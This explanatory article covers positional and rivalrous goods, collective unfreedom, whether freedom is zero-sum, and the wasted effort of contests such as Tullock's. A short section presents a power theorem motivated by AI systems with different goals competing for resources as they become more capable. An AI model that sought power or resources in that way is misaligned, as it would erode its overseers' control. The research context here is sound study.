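# Positional and rivalrous goods as limits on expanding everyone's options

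## What are positional and rivalrous goods?

A positional good is one that stays limited, by scarcity or by rank, however productive a society becomes. Common examples are top jobs, first prizes, quiet beaches and high social status. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* to help explain why economic growth had disappointed people in rich countries. Economists and philosophers have used it since, though not always with the same meaning.

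### Rivalry, and why it is not enough

Rivalry is an older and simpler idea. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less, or none, for others. If one person eats an apple, nobody else can eat it. By contrast, any number of people can use a melody or a mathematical proof at once, and a copy costs next to nothing. In *Note Biografiche*, which looks back on the ideas of his father, Fred Hirsch, Donald Hirsch gives an example that involves both kinds of good. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it was putting all its course materials on the web for anyone to read, but stressed that this was not an MIT education. The online materials are not rivalrous, but classroom seats are.

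Whether everyone can have a rivalrous good depends on whether its supply can grow enough. An apple is rivalrous because only one person can eat it, but farmers can plant more trees until there is an apple for everybody. A front-row seat at the opera is also rivalrous, but no amount of investment will fit the whole audience into the front row, because any new rows must go behind it. The dictionary entry *positional economy* pairs the opera seats with the presidency of a company, which not everyone can hold however much productivity grows.

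### Hirsch's two economies

Hirsch built his theory on the difference between what he called the material economy and the positional economy. The material economy is all output for which productivity per unit of labour can keep rising. It includes physical goods such as food and refrigerators, as well as services that machines can take over without customers noticing a loss of quality. These things are scarce enough to have a price, but they become less scarce as technology improves. The positional economy consists of goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are either scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or apt to become crowded when more people use them.

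In a 1958 essay, the economist Roy Harrod had already drawn a similar contrast between "democratic wealth", which can come within everyone's reach, and "oligarchic wealth", which never can, such as an old masterpiece, a home in the choicest part of New York, or a mansion that needs a large staff. Hirsch treated Harrod's contrast as more or less the same as his own. *What is a positional good?* (2025), a close reading of Hirsch's book by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, shows that the two are not quite the same. For example, a congested road belongs to Hirsch's positional economy, yet in the long run a government may be able to build enough road for everybody.

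In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, the opening part of his 1976 book, Hirsch argued that scarcity has many causes, some much easier to remove than others. He distinguished physical scarcity from two social kinds.

Physical scarcity is the plainest. There are only so many Rembrandts, because only paintings by Rembrandt count and Rembrandt is dead.

Direct social scarcity arises when people want a thing because few others have it. Status symbols are the typical example. A factory could make a million more of them, but if everybody had one, owning it would no longer confer the distinction that buyers wanted. Hirsch attributed this kind of scarcity to motives such as envy, emulation and pride.

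Incidental social scarcity involves no such motives. People want the thing for its own sake, but other people's use spoils it. Hirsch's best example is the undiscovered tourist destination, which loses what travellers came for once enough of them find it, even though the place is still as beautiful. In a passage that Holt (2016) quotes in *Three Distributive Problems of the Twenty First Century*, Hirsch treats the traffic jam as a special case of this wider "social congestion".

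The kinds overlap. A Rembrandt makes a good status symbol because it is physically scarce, and a change of fashion can cause a physical shortage of something few people wanted the year before.

### Three definitions

Hirsch never wrote down a compact definition of a positional good. Tyssedal reconstructs it as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least without a loss of quality, and at least in the short or medium term. "Scarce" excludes air and seawater, which are finite but which nobody has to compete for. The clause about quality covers the tourist village, which can take more visitors but would then no longer be undiscovered. The clause about time covers the road, whose capacity is fixed only in the short or medium term. Tyssedal adds a condition that Hirsch left implicit, that no good substitute is available, since a fixed number of originals would hardly matter if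 something plentiful served as well.

The name "positional" also fits this reading because, when there are too few units to go round, access usually depends on a person's position in some *other* distribution, such as income for a plot by the sea or qualifications for a senior post. Hirsch described such goods as being allocated through crowding, auctions and increasingly strict screening. Tyssedal calls these goods "fixed-supply goods". A "place" here means one unit of such a good, such as a job, a seat or a rank.

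The most common definition in economics comes from Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) defines a positional good as "one whose utility depends on how it compares with others in the same category". His example is a suit for a job interview. If some candidates wear expensive suits, the others make a weaker impression in clothes that would otherwise have been good enough. Frank's later wording requires that the value depend "relatively heavily" on comparison, because the value of nearly everything depends on it a little. The short name for this sense is "comparative good". The comparison need not involve vanity or an audience. Tyssedal gives the example of headphones that sound worse to their owner after the owner has used a better pair.

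Philosophers mostly follow the definition in Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 paper. As Brighouse (2004) summarizes it in *More on Positional Goods*, a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on where they stand relative to others who have more or less of it. The main type is competitive means, which are goods that help people in a contest. The leading cases are education, legal representation and the means of political influence. How useful these goods are depends on what the other side has, so a competent lawyer is worth less to a client whose opponent has hired a brilliant one. Brighouse and Swift infer that growth cannot help those who have least of such a good, and write that "the only way to give more to some is to give less to others" (quoted in Freiman 2014, *Priority and Position*).

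### Where the definitions part

These three descriptions are equivalent for the top of any ranking. Only one house in the street can be the best, a limit that Frank says is "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". The descriptions differ elsewhere, and Tyssedal's comparison of them relies on a handful of cases.

The foreshore, the strip of land that gives access to the sea, is scarce and nobody can make much more of it, so it is a fixed-supply good. But people want it for the swimming and the view, not because it compares well with other people's foreshore. Houses in general are not in fixed supply, since builders can put up more and larger ones more or less indefinitely, but how satisfied people are with a house depends a good deal on the houses around it. People value health mainly for itself, and household spending on it looks like spending on goods that Frank would call nonpositional.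 Brighouse and Swift nevertheless count it as a "latent" positional good, because a healthy applicant has an edge over a sick one in the competition for jobs.

The table sorts five cases by all three definitions.

| | Fixed supply (Hirsch) | Comparison (Frank) | Place in the distribution (Brighouse and Swift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet beach | Yes: coastline is limited and crowds end the quiet | Mostly no: people enjoy it for itself | Mostly no, unless a house on it marks its owner's standing |
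| A large house | No, apart from sought-after sites and the very top of the range | Yes: "large" means larger than the neighbours' | In part: prestige depends on other houses, shelter does not |
| A degree | No for degrees in general; yes for elite ones | Yes, so far as employers compare candidates | Yes: a standard case of competitive means |
| A championship title | Yes: one per contest | Yes: it consists in having beaten the rest | Yes: it would be worth little if every entrant held it |
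| Health | No: one person's recovery uses up nobody else's | Mostly no | In part: it helps in competition for jobs |

Only the title gets an unqualified yes in every column. Yvette Drissen points out in *A Losing Game* (2023) that economists and philosophers can both count a beachfront property as positional, but for different reasons. For Hirsch, it is positional because nobody can make more beachfront, while for Brighouse and Swift, it is positional because its value to the owner may depend on how many of the owner's peers also have one. The degree shows that a good can be positional without being rivalrous in any ordinary way. One student's diploma does not use up another's, but it can make the other diploma less useful to its holder when both apply for the same job.

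Tyssedal thinks Hirsch's sense is the most basic of the three because people compete over the means when the end is scarce. For example, having a better degree than other applicants is valuable because there are few attractive jobs. If everyone could have a job of that quality, the ranking of degrees would matter much less. People who care nothing for status can therefore still be drawn into a demanding competition if they all want the same scarce thing, which an account based only on comparison would not explain. Tyssedal would keep Frank's concept, which has a large body of research behind it, and drop Brighouse and Swift's, partly because it too easily leads people to suppose that taking education away from those who have the most must benefit those who have the least.

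The argument from scarce ends is convincing for jobs. It fits lawsuits less well, as Tyssedal concedes in a note, because although two opponents cannot both win, it would be odd to call the verdict each wants a scarce good. Keeping all three ideas and giving each its own name is therefore of some use.

### What people can reach, singly and together

A person's reachable outcomes are the future states they can bring about by their own choices. These outcomes also depend on what other people choose. Holt gives the example of a beach an hour's drive away on a fine weekend. Any one driver can get there within the hour if the others stay home, but they can't all do so, because the trip takes two or three hours when everyone goes.

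Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Such a situation is constant-sum if the parties' gains add up to the same total whatever they do, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Hirsch called the competition for positional goods "a zero-sum game", in which winners gain what losers lose. He also argued at length that this competition is wasteful. The two claims seem to contradict each other, because the total in a zero-sum game is fixed and so none of it can be wasted.

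Suppose ten people apply for three posts, each worth 100 to whoever gets it. However the applicants behave, three posts are filled and the total value is 300, so at this stage the situation is constant-sum. Now suppose every applicant spends 20 on extra preparation and their ranking doesn't change. The same three people get the posts, but the ten have spent 200 between them, which reduces the net total to 100. Nobody has gained from the extra preparation, and each applicant is 20 worse off. This kind of competition is negative-sum, meaning that its gains and losses add up to less than zero, and the loss comes from the effort applicants put into getting a fixed number of posts. Effort spent on outranking others to get a place is called positional competition.

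The example assumes that a post is worth the same to everybody, and Drissen objects to the zero-sum label on this point. Ana and Ben both want to lead their party, but for Ana it is a lifelong ambition, while Ben would not much mind losing. The number of posts is the same whoever wins, but total well-being is higher if Ana does, so a contest that is constant-sum in posts need not be constant-sum in well-being. One person's gain of 5 may come with a loss of 1 or of 10 for the other. Drissen prefers the term "win-lose" competition, meaning that one side's gain always involves some loss for another, though not necessarily an equal one.

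Even competition for places is strictly constant-sum only when the supply is completely fixed. Nobody can acquire a Rembrandt except from, or instead of, somebody else. Much of what Hirsch discussed has a less rigid supply. In a leafy suburb of 100 houses, a developer might add three while keeping the streets as green as before. Three more families then have what they wanted without anyone moving out. The total has gone up, so the situation was not constant-sum, although it feels much as if it were to the hundreds of families still on the waiting list. If the developer goes on to 300 houses, everyone has an address there, but the suburb is no longer the leafy place they wanted. Near-fixed supply therefore leaves some room for gains that leave nobody worse off. How much depends on the good and on how long people are prepared to wait for improvements such as a new road or a replanted wood.

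Brighouse and Swift note that some goods have both positional and non-positional value. Donald Hirsch makes the point about schooling. If modern production needs a broadly educated workforce, more education can make everybody more prosperous, even as graduates go on competing with one another for the best jobs. The same years at school may teach someone to read a contract, which every citizen could learn to do, and make them the best-qualified applicant for a job, which only one person can be. So whether something can be expanded for everyone at once has to be judged for each option, not for each good as a whole.

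## When must one person's gain in options be another's loss?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a room with a single heavy key and one exit, a huge locked door. Anyone who carries the key to the door can open it and leave. But a jailer has fitted the door with sensors so that it lets only one person out, then closes, and nobody still inside can open it again, though in Cohen's story no one leaves.

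Each of the ten is free to leave, since nobody is standing in the way. But each has this freedom only as long as the other nine don't use theirs, so Cohen called the ten collectively unfree to leave. Only one prisoner can get out, though it could be any of them.

Cohen meant the room to resemble the position of the working class. Some defenders of capitalism argue that nobody forces workers to sell their labour, because any worker could start a small business. *G. A. Cohen "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom"*, a set of lecture notes on Cohen's essay, reduces Cohen's reply to two claims about British workers. The first is that there are more ways out of the working class than workers trying to leave it, so each worker is free to leave. The second is that there are far fewer ways out than workers, so they cannot all leave.

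Both claims can be true because there can be enough exits for everyone who tries to leave but not enough for everybody. As long as few people try, all of them may succeed, and nobody learns from experience that the exits are limited. Cohen thought few would try because escape is hard, because people brought up as workers may find it difficult to be anything else, and because some would not want to put others through what they had gone through.

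### Does it matter that they cannot all leave?

Frank Hindriks, a philosopher at Groningen, objects to the word "unfree". He argues that only a group that can make decisions, such as a company or a committee, can be free or unfree as a group, and ten strangers in a room are not such a group. Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, sets this objection aside because Cohen's claim concerns what individuals can do given what others do, not what a group can do when it acts as one. Even if Hindriks is right about the word, no two prisoners can both get out.

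Another objection is that the prisoners may be unable to leave but not unfree to leave. Suppose the ten are miners in a cave with a hole that will let only one of them through, and no person is keeping them there. Cohen answered that the miners do seem to be forced to stay, that whoever escaped would be imprisoned by nobody but would imprison the rest, and that being unable to escape would be a moral concern in any case. The dispute is about who is responsible for the limit on what the ten can do together, which is the same in the cave as in the room.

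A third group of critics accept that collective unfreedom exists but doubt that it is bad. Harvard cannot admit every qualified applicant, and few people think this makes the applicants unfree in any troubling way. John Gray similarly argued that telephone subscribers cannot all use the network at once, yet nobody thinks the network has made them unfree. Cohen replied that whether collective unfreedom is bad depends on what people cannot all do. A student rejected by Harvard can go to Princeton or Yale, but workers who cannot leave their class must keep taking orders from an employer. Tyssedal adds the same condition about substitutes to Hirsch's definition.

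Schmidt is concerned with how to count freedom. In a room with a normal door, unlike in Cohen's room, everyone can leave in turn. If a society's freedom is the sum of its members' freedoms, and each prisoner is free to leave in both rooms, then the two rooms contain the same amount of freedom, which cannot be right.

Requiring that everyone be able to use a freedom at once would be too strict, since no subscriber in Gray's telephone example would then be free to make a call. Schmidt instead uses the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known modern proponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, a person is less free if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that power, even if it is never used. Any prisoner in Cohen's room has such power, because they can permanently take away the others' liberty by walking through the door.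 A telephone subscriber does not, since only a great many callers acting together could block the line.

Matthew Kramer, who defends a more traditional liberal theory, explains the difference between the rooms another way. On his account, the only way to leave Cohen's room is to trap nine people, and that option is worth less than the option of simply leaving. Schmidt answers with a variation in which nine of the prisoners are convicts who, if trapped, would only serve the sentences they deserve. The tenth is an innocent person who must wait two hours before trying the door and will stay locked up for life if someone else leaves first. The innocent person would not wrong the convicts by leaving, but Kramer's explanation does not account for the two hours in which that person's whole future depends on what the convicts decide.

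Schmidt explains well what is wrong with the room, but to find out whether everyone's options can grow, we only need to count how many people could each leave if the others stayed, and how many could leave together. In Cohen's room these counts are ten and one. Suppose the jailer resets the door so that three can go through. The second count rises to three, and the prisoners are clearly better off. The first count is still ten, because each prisoner could already leave if the others stayed.

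### Is the total amount of freedom fixed?

Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, went further than Cohen and argued that the total amount of freedom can never change, so whatever freedom one person gains, others lose. Steiner's *An Essay on Rights* contains a "Law of Conservation of Liberty", according to which there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty".

The argument starts by defining a person as unfree to do something if, and only if, another person makes it impossible. Every action needs physical things, if only a place to stand. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), a blog essay on libertarian theories of freedom, argues that if I am free to perform an action, I must have the things it requires, or be able to have them if I try. If I have them, other people do not. My freedom to act therefore implies that others are unfree to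 perform actions that need the same things at the same time.

*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a critical review, reports two of Steiner's examples. In the first, Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete for the men's singles title at Wimbledon in 1990, but they could not both have been free to win it. In the second, Steiner argued that we are not necessarily freer than the people of classical Athens just because we can go to the refrigerator for a beer and they could not. Each new refrigerator gives its owner the freedom to take beer from it, but it also gives the neighbours a new unfreedom, since the owner will not let them take any.

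A small calculation shows how such a total could stay constant. If ten households on a street each buy a refrigerator, each controls one tenth of the street's refrigerators, and the ten shares add up to 1. If every household buys a second one, each still controls a tenth, and the total is still 1, because shares of control always add up to 1 however much there is to control.

But a share of control is not the same as an option. When none of the ten households on a street had a refrigerator, none could get a cold beer at home. Now each has one, and all ten can. My neighbours cannot open my refrigerator, but they could not before I bought it either. Steiner counted the new unfreedom against the new freedom. If we count reachable outcomes instead, all ten households have gained an option and none has lost one.

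The 1996 review disputes the premise that only one person at a time can have a given freedom. For example, neither Becker nor McEnroe meant to concede their match, but each was free to concede because the other was doing nothing to prevent it, although they could not both have conceded. The review also distinguishes a strong sense of being free to take a particular seat on a bus, in which nobody else *could* take it, from a weak sense, in which nobody else *will*. Steiner's law depends on the strong sense. In the weak sense, many people can be free to take the same seat, just as ten prisoners are free to use the same exit.

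Ian Carter shares Steiner's view that only other people can make a person unfree, but does not treat the total amount of freedom as fixed. In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) compares how much freedom groups as well as individuals have, and analyses constraints in terms of which actions are physically possible together. The set of actions that are possible together can vary a great deal. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) gives the example of the Australian government fencing off the entire outback, which would make a resident of Milan unfree to go there, whether or not they ever wanted to.

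Carter uses the fence to show that a government can rule out someone's action without violence, but the example is also a problem for Steiner's law. If the government took down the fence, thousands of people could enter the outback on the same day without keeping each other out, and government officials could still go wherever they went before. A defender of the law could say that the government has gained exactly the control that everyone else has lost. That is plausible for a patch of ground just big enough for one person, but the outback has room for many people at once.

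Steiner's law is more persuasive when the freedom in question is control over another person. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay on whether libertarians should try to maximize freedom, discusses the abolition of slavery in the United States. Abolition gave enslaved people control over their own labour by taking away the owners' freedom to force them to work, so one side's gain required the other's loss. The essay concludes that it is hard to say what happened to the total amount of freedom, but it calls the owners' loss a good thing. The distribution of freedom can matter a great deal even when the total cannot grow.

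### Power and Pagano's definition

Political theorists have had much the same argument about power. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds the zero-sum view in writers from Thucydides to modern theorists of international relations, and both views in Thomas Hobbes. In an early work, Hobbes held that power is only the excess of one person's power over another's, so that equal powers cancel out. By this definition, a person can gain power only if someone else loses it. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes instead defined a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future apparent good. This definition does not imply that one person's gain must be another's loss.

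The economist Ugo Pagano defined positional goods as zero-sum. When one person consumes a private good, such as an apple, other people consume none of it. With a public good, such as street lighting, everyone consumes the same amount. When one person consumes a positional good, someone else must consume a matching negative amount. The main examples are power over people, since a person can give orders only if someone else has to take them, and social rank, since a person can be above others only if those others are below.

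Pagano's definition is narrower than Hirsch's. It excludes the quiet beach, because a swimmer who finds the beach full gets zero beach, not a negative amount. It covers only cases in which one person cannot gain unless another loses, whatever technology or planning can do about supply.

### A theorem about power in constant-sum games

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working with the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, proved a theorem about power in something close to the sense used in *Leviathan*. They wanted to make precise the idea that AI systems with different goals will come to compete for resources as they become more capable. The theorem applies to players of any kind.

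It uses what game theorists call a Bayesian game. Each player $i$ privately learns a type $t_i$, which determines what that player wants. All the players then choose their actions at the same time, and each receives a reward that depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy is a rule that tells a player what to do for each type, and it may involve choosing at random. Write $\sigma$ for the strategies of all the players and $\sigma_{-i}$ for those of everyone except $i$. Let $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ be the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$, given their type and the others' strategies. The player's power is then

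$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right].$$

A player's power is the best result they could get given how the others behave, averaged over the goals they might have. Because power measures what the player could get, it does not depend on the strategy they actually use.

Now suppose the game is constant-sum, so the players' rewards always add up to a fixed total $c$. Then the players' powers add up to at least $c$, with equality if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof takes four steps.

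1. Whatever a player's type, their best action does at least as well as the action, or mix of actions, that they actually play. A player's power is therefore at least as great as the reward they can actually expect.
2. Since this is true of each player, the sum of the powers is at least the sum of the expected rewards.
3. The rewards add up to $c$ in every outcome, so the expected rewards also add up to $c$. Hence the powers add up to at least $c$.
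4. The two sums are equal only if no player's power exceeds their expected reward. That is so exactly when every player is already making a best reply to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies is about the simplest game to try this on. Ruth and Sam each choose heads or tails. Ruth wins if the coins match, and Sam wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so $c$ is 1. Each player has only one type, so there is nothing to average over.

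Suppose both always play heads. Ruth can get 1 by continuing to play heads, and Sam can get 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, and the sum is 2, although only one of them can win. Now suppose both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can win more than half the time, so each has a power of ½ and the sum is 1. The table adds two cases in between.

| How they play | Ruth's power | Sam's power | Sum |
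|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both mix evenly | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Ruth mixes evenly; Sam plays heads three times in four | ¾ | ½ | 1¼ |
| Ruth always plays heads; Sam plays heads three times in four | ¾ | 1 | 1¾ |

Each sum exceeds 1 by the total of what each player could gain by improving their play while the other plays as before. When both always play heads, Sam could gain 1 by playing differently. That 1 counts towards Sam's power because Sam could get it, and towards Ruth's because she already receives it.

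The players have the most power between them when they play badly. According to Stavrianos, this is because a player who improves takes away the others' chance to profit from that player's mistakes. In a chess game between two beginners, either could win easily by playing well, whereas two experts leave each other much less to exploit. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as players get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

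The inference holds if Ruth and Sam end up in equilibrium, but it can fail before they get there. In the third row of the table, Ruth could do better by always playing heads. In the fourth row she does so, and the sum rises from 1¼ to 1¾ because she has become predictable and Sam can now take advantage of that.

Cohen's room has the same structure. Suppose each prisoner gets a reward of 1 for getting out and 0 for staying in, and if several rush for the key, each is equally likely to get it. If all ten sit still, any one of them could leave, so each has a power of 1 and the powers add up to 10. If all ten rush, each has one chance in ten, and the powers add up to 1, although the door is the same. Options counted person by person, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, can therefore add up to far more than the group could ever have together, but only while most people leave their options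 unused.

### Where the logic stops

Only the third step of the proof requires the game to be constant-sum. In any game, the players' total power is at least their total expected reward, and the two are equal exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, the total reward is fixed. So if the players start at an equilibrium and a new move or a change of rules gives one of them more power, the others must have less power in total, provided the constant stays the same and the players reach an equilibrium again.

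Few situations outside games and contests are like this. At the opposite extreme, everybody wants the same thing. Suppose two friends want to meet. Meeting at a café is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both go to the station, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone, so each has a power of 1. If both go to the café, each has a power of 2, so the sum rises from 2 to 4 and nobody loses.

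Stavrianos suspected that when all players have identical rewards, their powers add up to the most that each could have if the others did exactly what that player wanted. The friends at the station are a counterexample, since their powers add up to 2, not 4. Nothing is scarce for them, and they only need a way to agree on the café.

Most situations lie between these extremes. In them, one person's gain *must* be another's loss only when no remaining change would help someone without hurting anyone else. That is always the case in a constant-sum game, but in other situations it depends on where people start. In the leafy suburb, a newcomer's gain is nobody's loss until one more house would spoil the streets. After that, another family can move in only if someone moves out or the residents accept a less leafy suburb.

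## Why does competition for a fixed number of places waste effort?

Hirsch identified crowding, auctions and screening as three ways of allocating scarce places. As Tyssedal reads him, Hirsch thought all three tend to leave people worse off than if they could coordinate. His case is stronger for crowding and screening than for auctions.

### Crowding, auctions and screening

Crowding happens when nothing limits access. Hirsch's main example is the suburb, which can fill up and also lose its access to the countryside when another suburb is built farther out. Each family chose sensibly given the suburb it saw at the time, but the "tyranny of small decisions", as Hirsch called it, made the suburb less pleasant to live in.

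Where property rights or zoning rules keep people out, places go to the highest bidders. Hirsch's main example is land for leisure, such as a weekend plot by a lake. When everyone's income rises, the bids rise too, and the plots still go to the richest. Hirsch feared that people would then give up more and more free time to keep their relative income, in a "rat race at the societal level".

A high price is not in itself a waste, because it transfers money from buyers to sellers. If three plots sell for 150,000 each instead of 100,000, the buyers pay an extra 150,000 in total, which goes to the sellers, and the losing bidders keep their money. If the buyers worked overtime to raise the money, that work also produced goods or services for other people. Buyers as a group would do better if they all agreed to bid less, but the sellers would do worse.

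When screening decides who gets a place, the losers get nothing back. Hirsch gives the example of leadership jobs, where employers raise their requirements as more people with long educations apply. Applicants then spend extra years and money to get jobs that their predecessors got with less, and nobody receives those years as payment. Hirsch wrote, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," which Xiao (2024) uses as an epigraph.

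### How much will rivals spend?

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such a contest. There are $n$ equal rivals and one prize worth $V$. Rival $i$ puts in effort $e_i$, which costs $c$ per unit and which nobody refunds. A rival's chance of winning is their share of everyone's effort, as if each unit bought a raffle ticket. If the others put in $E$ units between them, rival $i$ can expect to gain

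$$\frac{e_i}{e_i+E}\,V - c\,e_i.$$

The result follows in four steps.

1. One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by $E/(e_i+E)^2$. A rival who wants to gain as much as possible adds effort until that extra chance is worth exactly what the unit costs, so $VE/(e_i+E)^2 = c$.
2. The rivals are alike, so in equilibrium they all put in the same effort $e$. The others' total is then $(n-1)e$ and the grand total is $ne$. The condition becomes $(n-1)V/(n^2e) = c$.
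3. Multiplying both sides by $e$ gives what each rival spends: $ce = (n-1)V/n^2$.
4. All $n$ rivals together spend $(n-1)V/n$.

The table gives the figures for a prize worth 100. Its last column shows each rival's expected gain if they all made no effort and drew lots.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each can expect, after costs | Each could expect by drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
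| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Ten rivals competing for one prize together put in effort worth nine tenths of its value. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, the same as in a random draw.

The rivals cannot easily stop, because when one holds back, another gains more from effort. Suppose two rivals promise each other to spend only 1 each. Each then has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 49. If one secretly spends 9 instead, that rival wins nine times in ten and has an expected gain of 81, while the other's expected gain falls to 9. Each rival's effort causes the others a loss that the rival does not bear. Frank, writing about consumer spending, calls this a positional externality.

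The cost $c$ does not appear in steps 3 and 4, so it affects how much effort people make but not how much they spend on it. If an hour of preparation costs 1, two rivals for a prize of 100 will prepare for 25 hours each. If the cost falls to 0.50, they will prepare for 50 hours each, and each will still spend 25. So if an AI assistant halved the cost of preparation for every rival, they would prepare twice as much and still spend the same amount.

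Luck, however, does affect spending. A more general version of the model raises each rival's effort to a power, which sets how much effort matters relative to luck. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, explain that at a power of 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a random draw, while at 1 it is the raffle. As the power grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and the losers don't get their effort back. An organizer who leaves more to chance therefore gives rivals less reason to spend, though the prize is less likely to go to whoever tries hardest.

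### What people spend in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually see who won a contest but not how much effort each contestant made, so they have tested the model mainly by paying volunteers to play it.

Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, studied how the number of rivals affects spending. In nine sessions at a laboratory in Pittsburgh, participants played ten rounds in groups of two, four or nine, with new groups in each round. Everyone started each round with 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them on a chance to win 1,000 tokens. At the end, the experimenters paid participants for one randomly chosen round, at 100 tokens to the dollar.

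| Group size | Predicted spending per person | Actual spending per person | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 500 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 750 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 |

The model predicts that each person will spend less as the group grows, but average spending hardly changed. Groups of nine therefore spent about $29 on a prize worth $10. Given how much the others spent, a participant in those groups would have done best to spend nothing and keep the 1,200 tokens, but the average participant ended a round with about 985.

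Participants also learned little from round to round. When those with a single rival changed their spending, they moved it in the profitable direction 65 per cent of the time. In groups of nine, the figure was 49 per cent, no better than chance.

Overspending is common in experiments of this kind. Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018) reports that average effort across 30 raffle-type experiments was 72 per cent higher than predicted. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta ran a contest with no prize, some participants still spent money on it, and those participants also spent more when there was a prize. Other explanations are mistakes, impulsiveness, and a wish to finish ahead of others even if it means earning less.

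Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed 39 results from the same 30 experiments. Each additional rival was associated with about 20 percentage points more overspending relative to the prediction. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because predicted spending per person falls as groups grow, while actual spending may not. Overspending was also higher when people played only once, which suggests that inexperience contributes to it, although two earlier analyses of the same data had found no clear difference. Chowdhury and Marini warn that they could not give the more precise experiments more weight, and that all 30 took place in five Western countries.

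Participants in these experiments were also spending money that the researchers had just given them. Up to a point, the more they received relative to the prize, the more they overspent. The 72 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much people overspend on careers, where they use their own time and money and have years to think about it. The model's predictions about what raises or lowers spending have been more accurate. Sheremeta reports that larger prizes and more contestants increase total effort, as the model predicts, and that people try less hard when luck matters more.

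Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021), in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, had 180 students compete for 25 rounds in groups of two or three, either with the same rivals throughout or with new ones each round. The prize was worth 180. The model predicts spending of 45 per person in pairs and 40 in groups of three, whether or not the rivals stay the same.

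Players in pairs spent 54 each when they kept the same rival and 59 when their rivals kept changing. A player who repeatedly faces the same single rival can answer high bids with high bids and low bids with low ones. In a group of three, a high bid meant to punish one rival also hurts the other, who may have done nothing to deserve it. Keeping the same rivals did not significantly reduce spending in groups of three, and those that stayed together spent a total of 179 on a prize worth 180. Most competitions for jobs or homes are more like these groups than the steady pairs, because they have many applicants, who seldom face the same rivals again.

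### Rat races

The rivals Tullock described overspend because there is only one prize. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) describes a related waste that does not depend on a fixed number of good jobs. It arises because employers cannot see how able people are, so they judge them by something easier to observe, such as how hard they work.

Suppose three-quarters of workers are strong and produce 100 a week, while the rest are weak and produce 60. Employers cannot tell them apart, but can see who stays late. For simplicity, assume the late hours produce nothing. The tiredness from each late hour is equivalent to a loss of 2 for a strong worker and 4 for a weak one.

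If nobody stays late, employers pay everyone the average, 90. If employers instead pay 100 to anyone who works ten late hours and 60 to everybody else, weak workers have no reason to stay, because the tiredness would be as bad for them as losing the extra 40 in pay. For strong workers, the tiredness is only as bad as losing 20, so they stay and end up with the equivalent of 80. Everyone is now worse off than when nobody stayed late and each worker had 90. But no strong worker can gain by going home on time, because employers would take that worker for a weak one and pay 60.

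If only one worker in four were strong, average pay would be 70, and the strong workers would gain by staying late. Workers as a group would still be worse off, because the late hours are a burden and produce nothing.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, apply this reasoning to large American law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote people who will keep working hard, and they look at how many hours a junior lawyer has billed to clients. As a result, junior lawyers work inefficiently long hours. Van Boxtel (2023), in *The Rat Race Revisited*, extends Akerlof's model with law, consulting and investment banking in mind, since all three combine high pay with long hours. Billed hours produce something, unlike the late hours in the example, but the last few are wasteful because the lawyer would value the time off more than the firm and its clients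 value the work.

### When effort produces something

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) presents the strongest case for competing over rank. In its model, two equally able workers decide how much skill to acquire. The one who produces more gets the higher of two salaries, however small the margin, and output depends partly on luck. As in Tullock's model, equal rivals invest equally and chance decides who wins. But here their skill also produces goods that the employer can sell.

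How much workers invest in skill depends on the gap between the winner's salary and the loser's. Suppose one more unit of skill adds 10 to the value of a worker's output and raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. With a salary gap of 200, that extra chance is worth 10 to the worker, the same as the skill adds to output. Workers then invest the efficient amount, as they would if the employer paid them for each unit they produced. With a gap of 300, the extra chance is worth 15, and workers will spend up to 15 on skill that adds only 10 to output.

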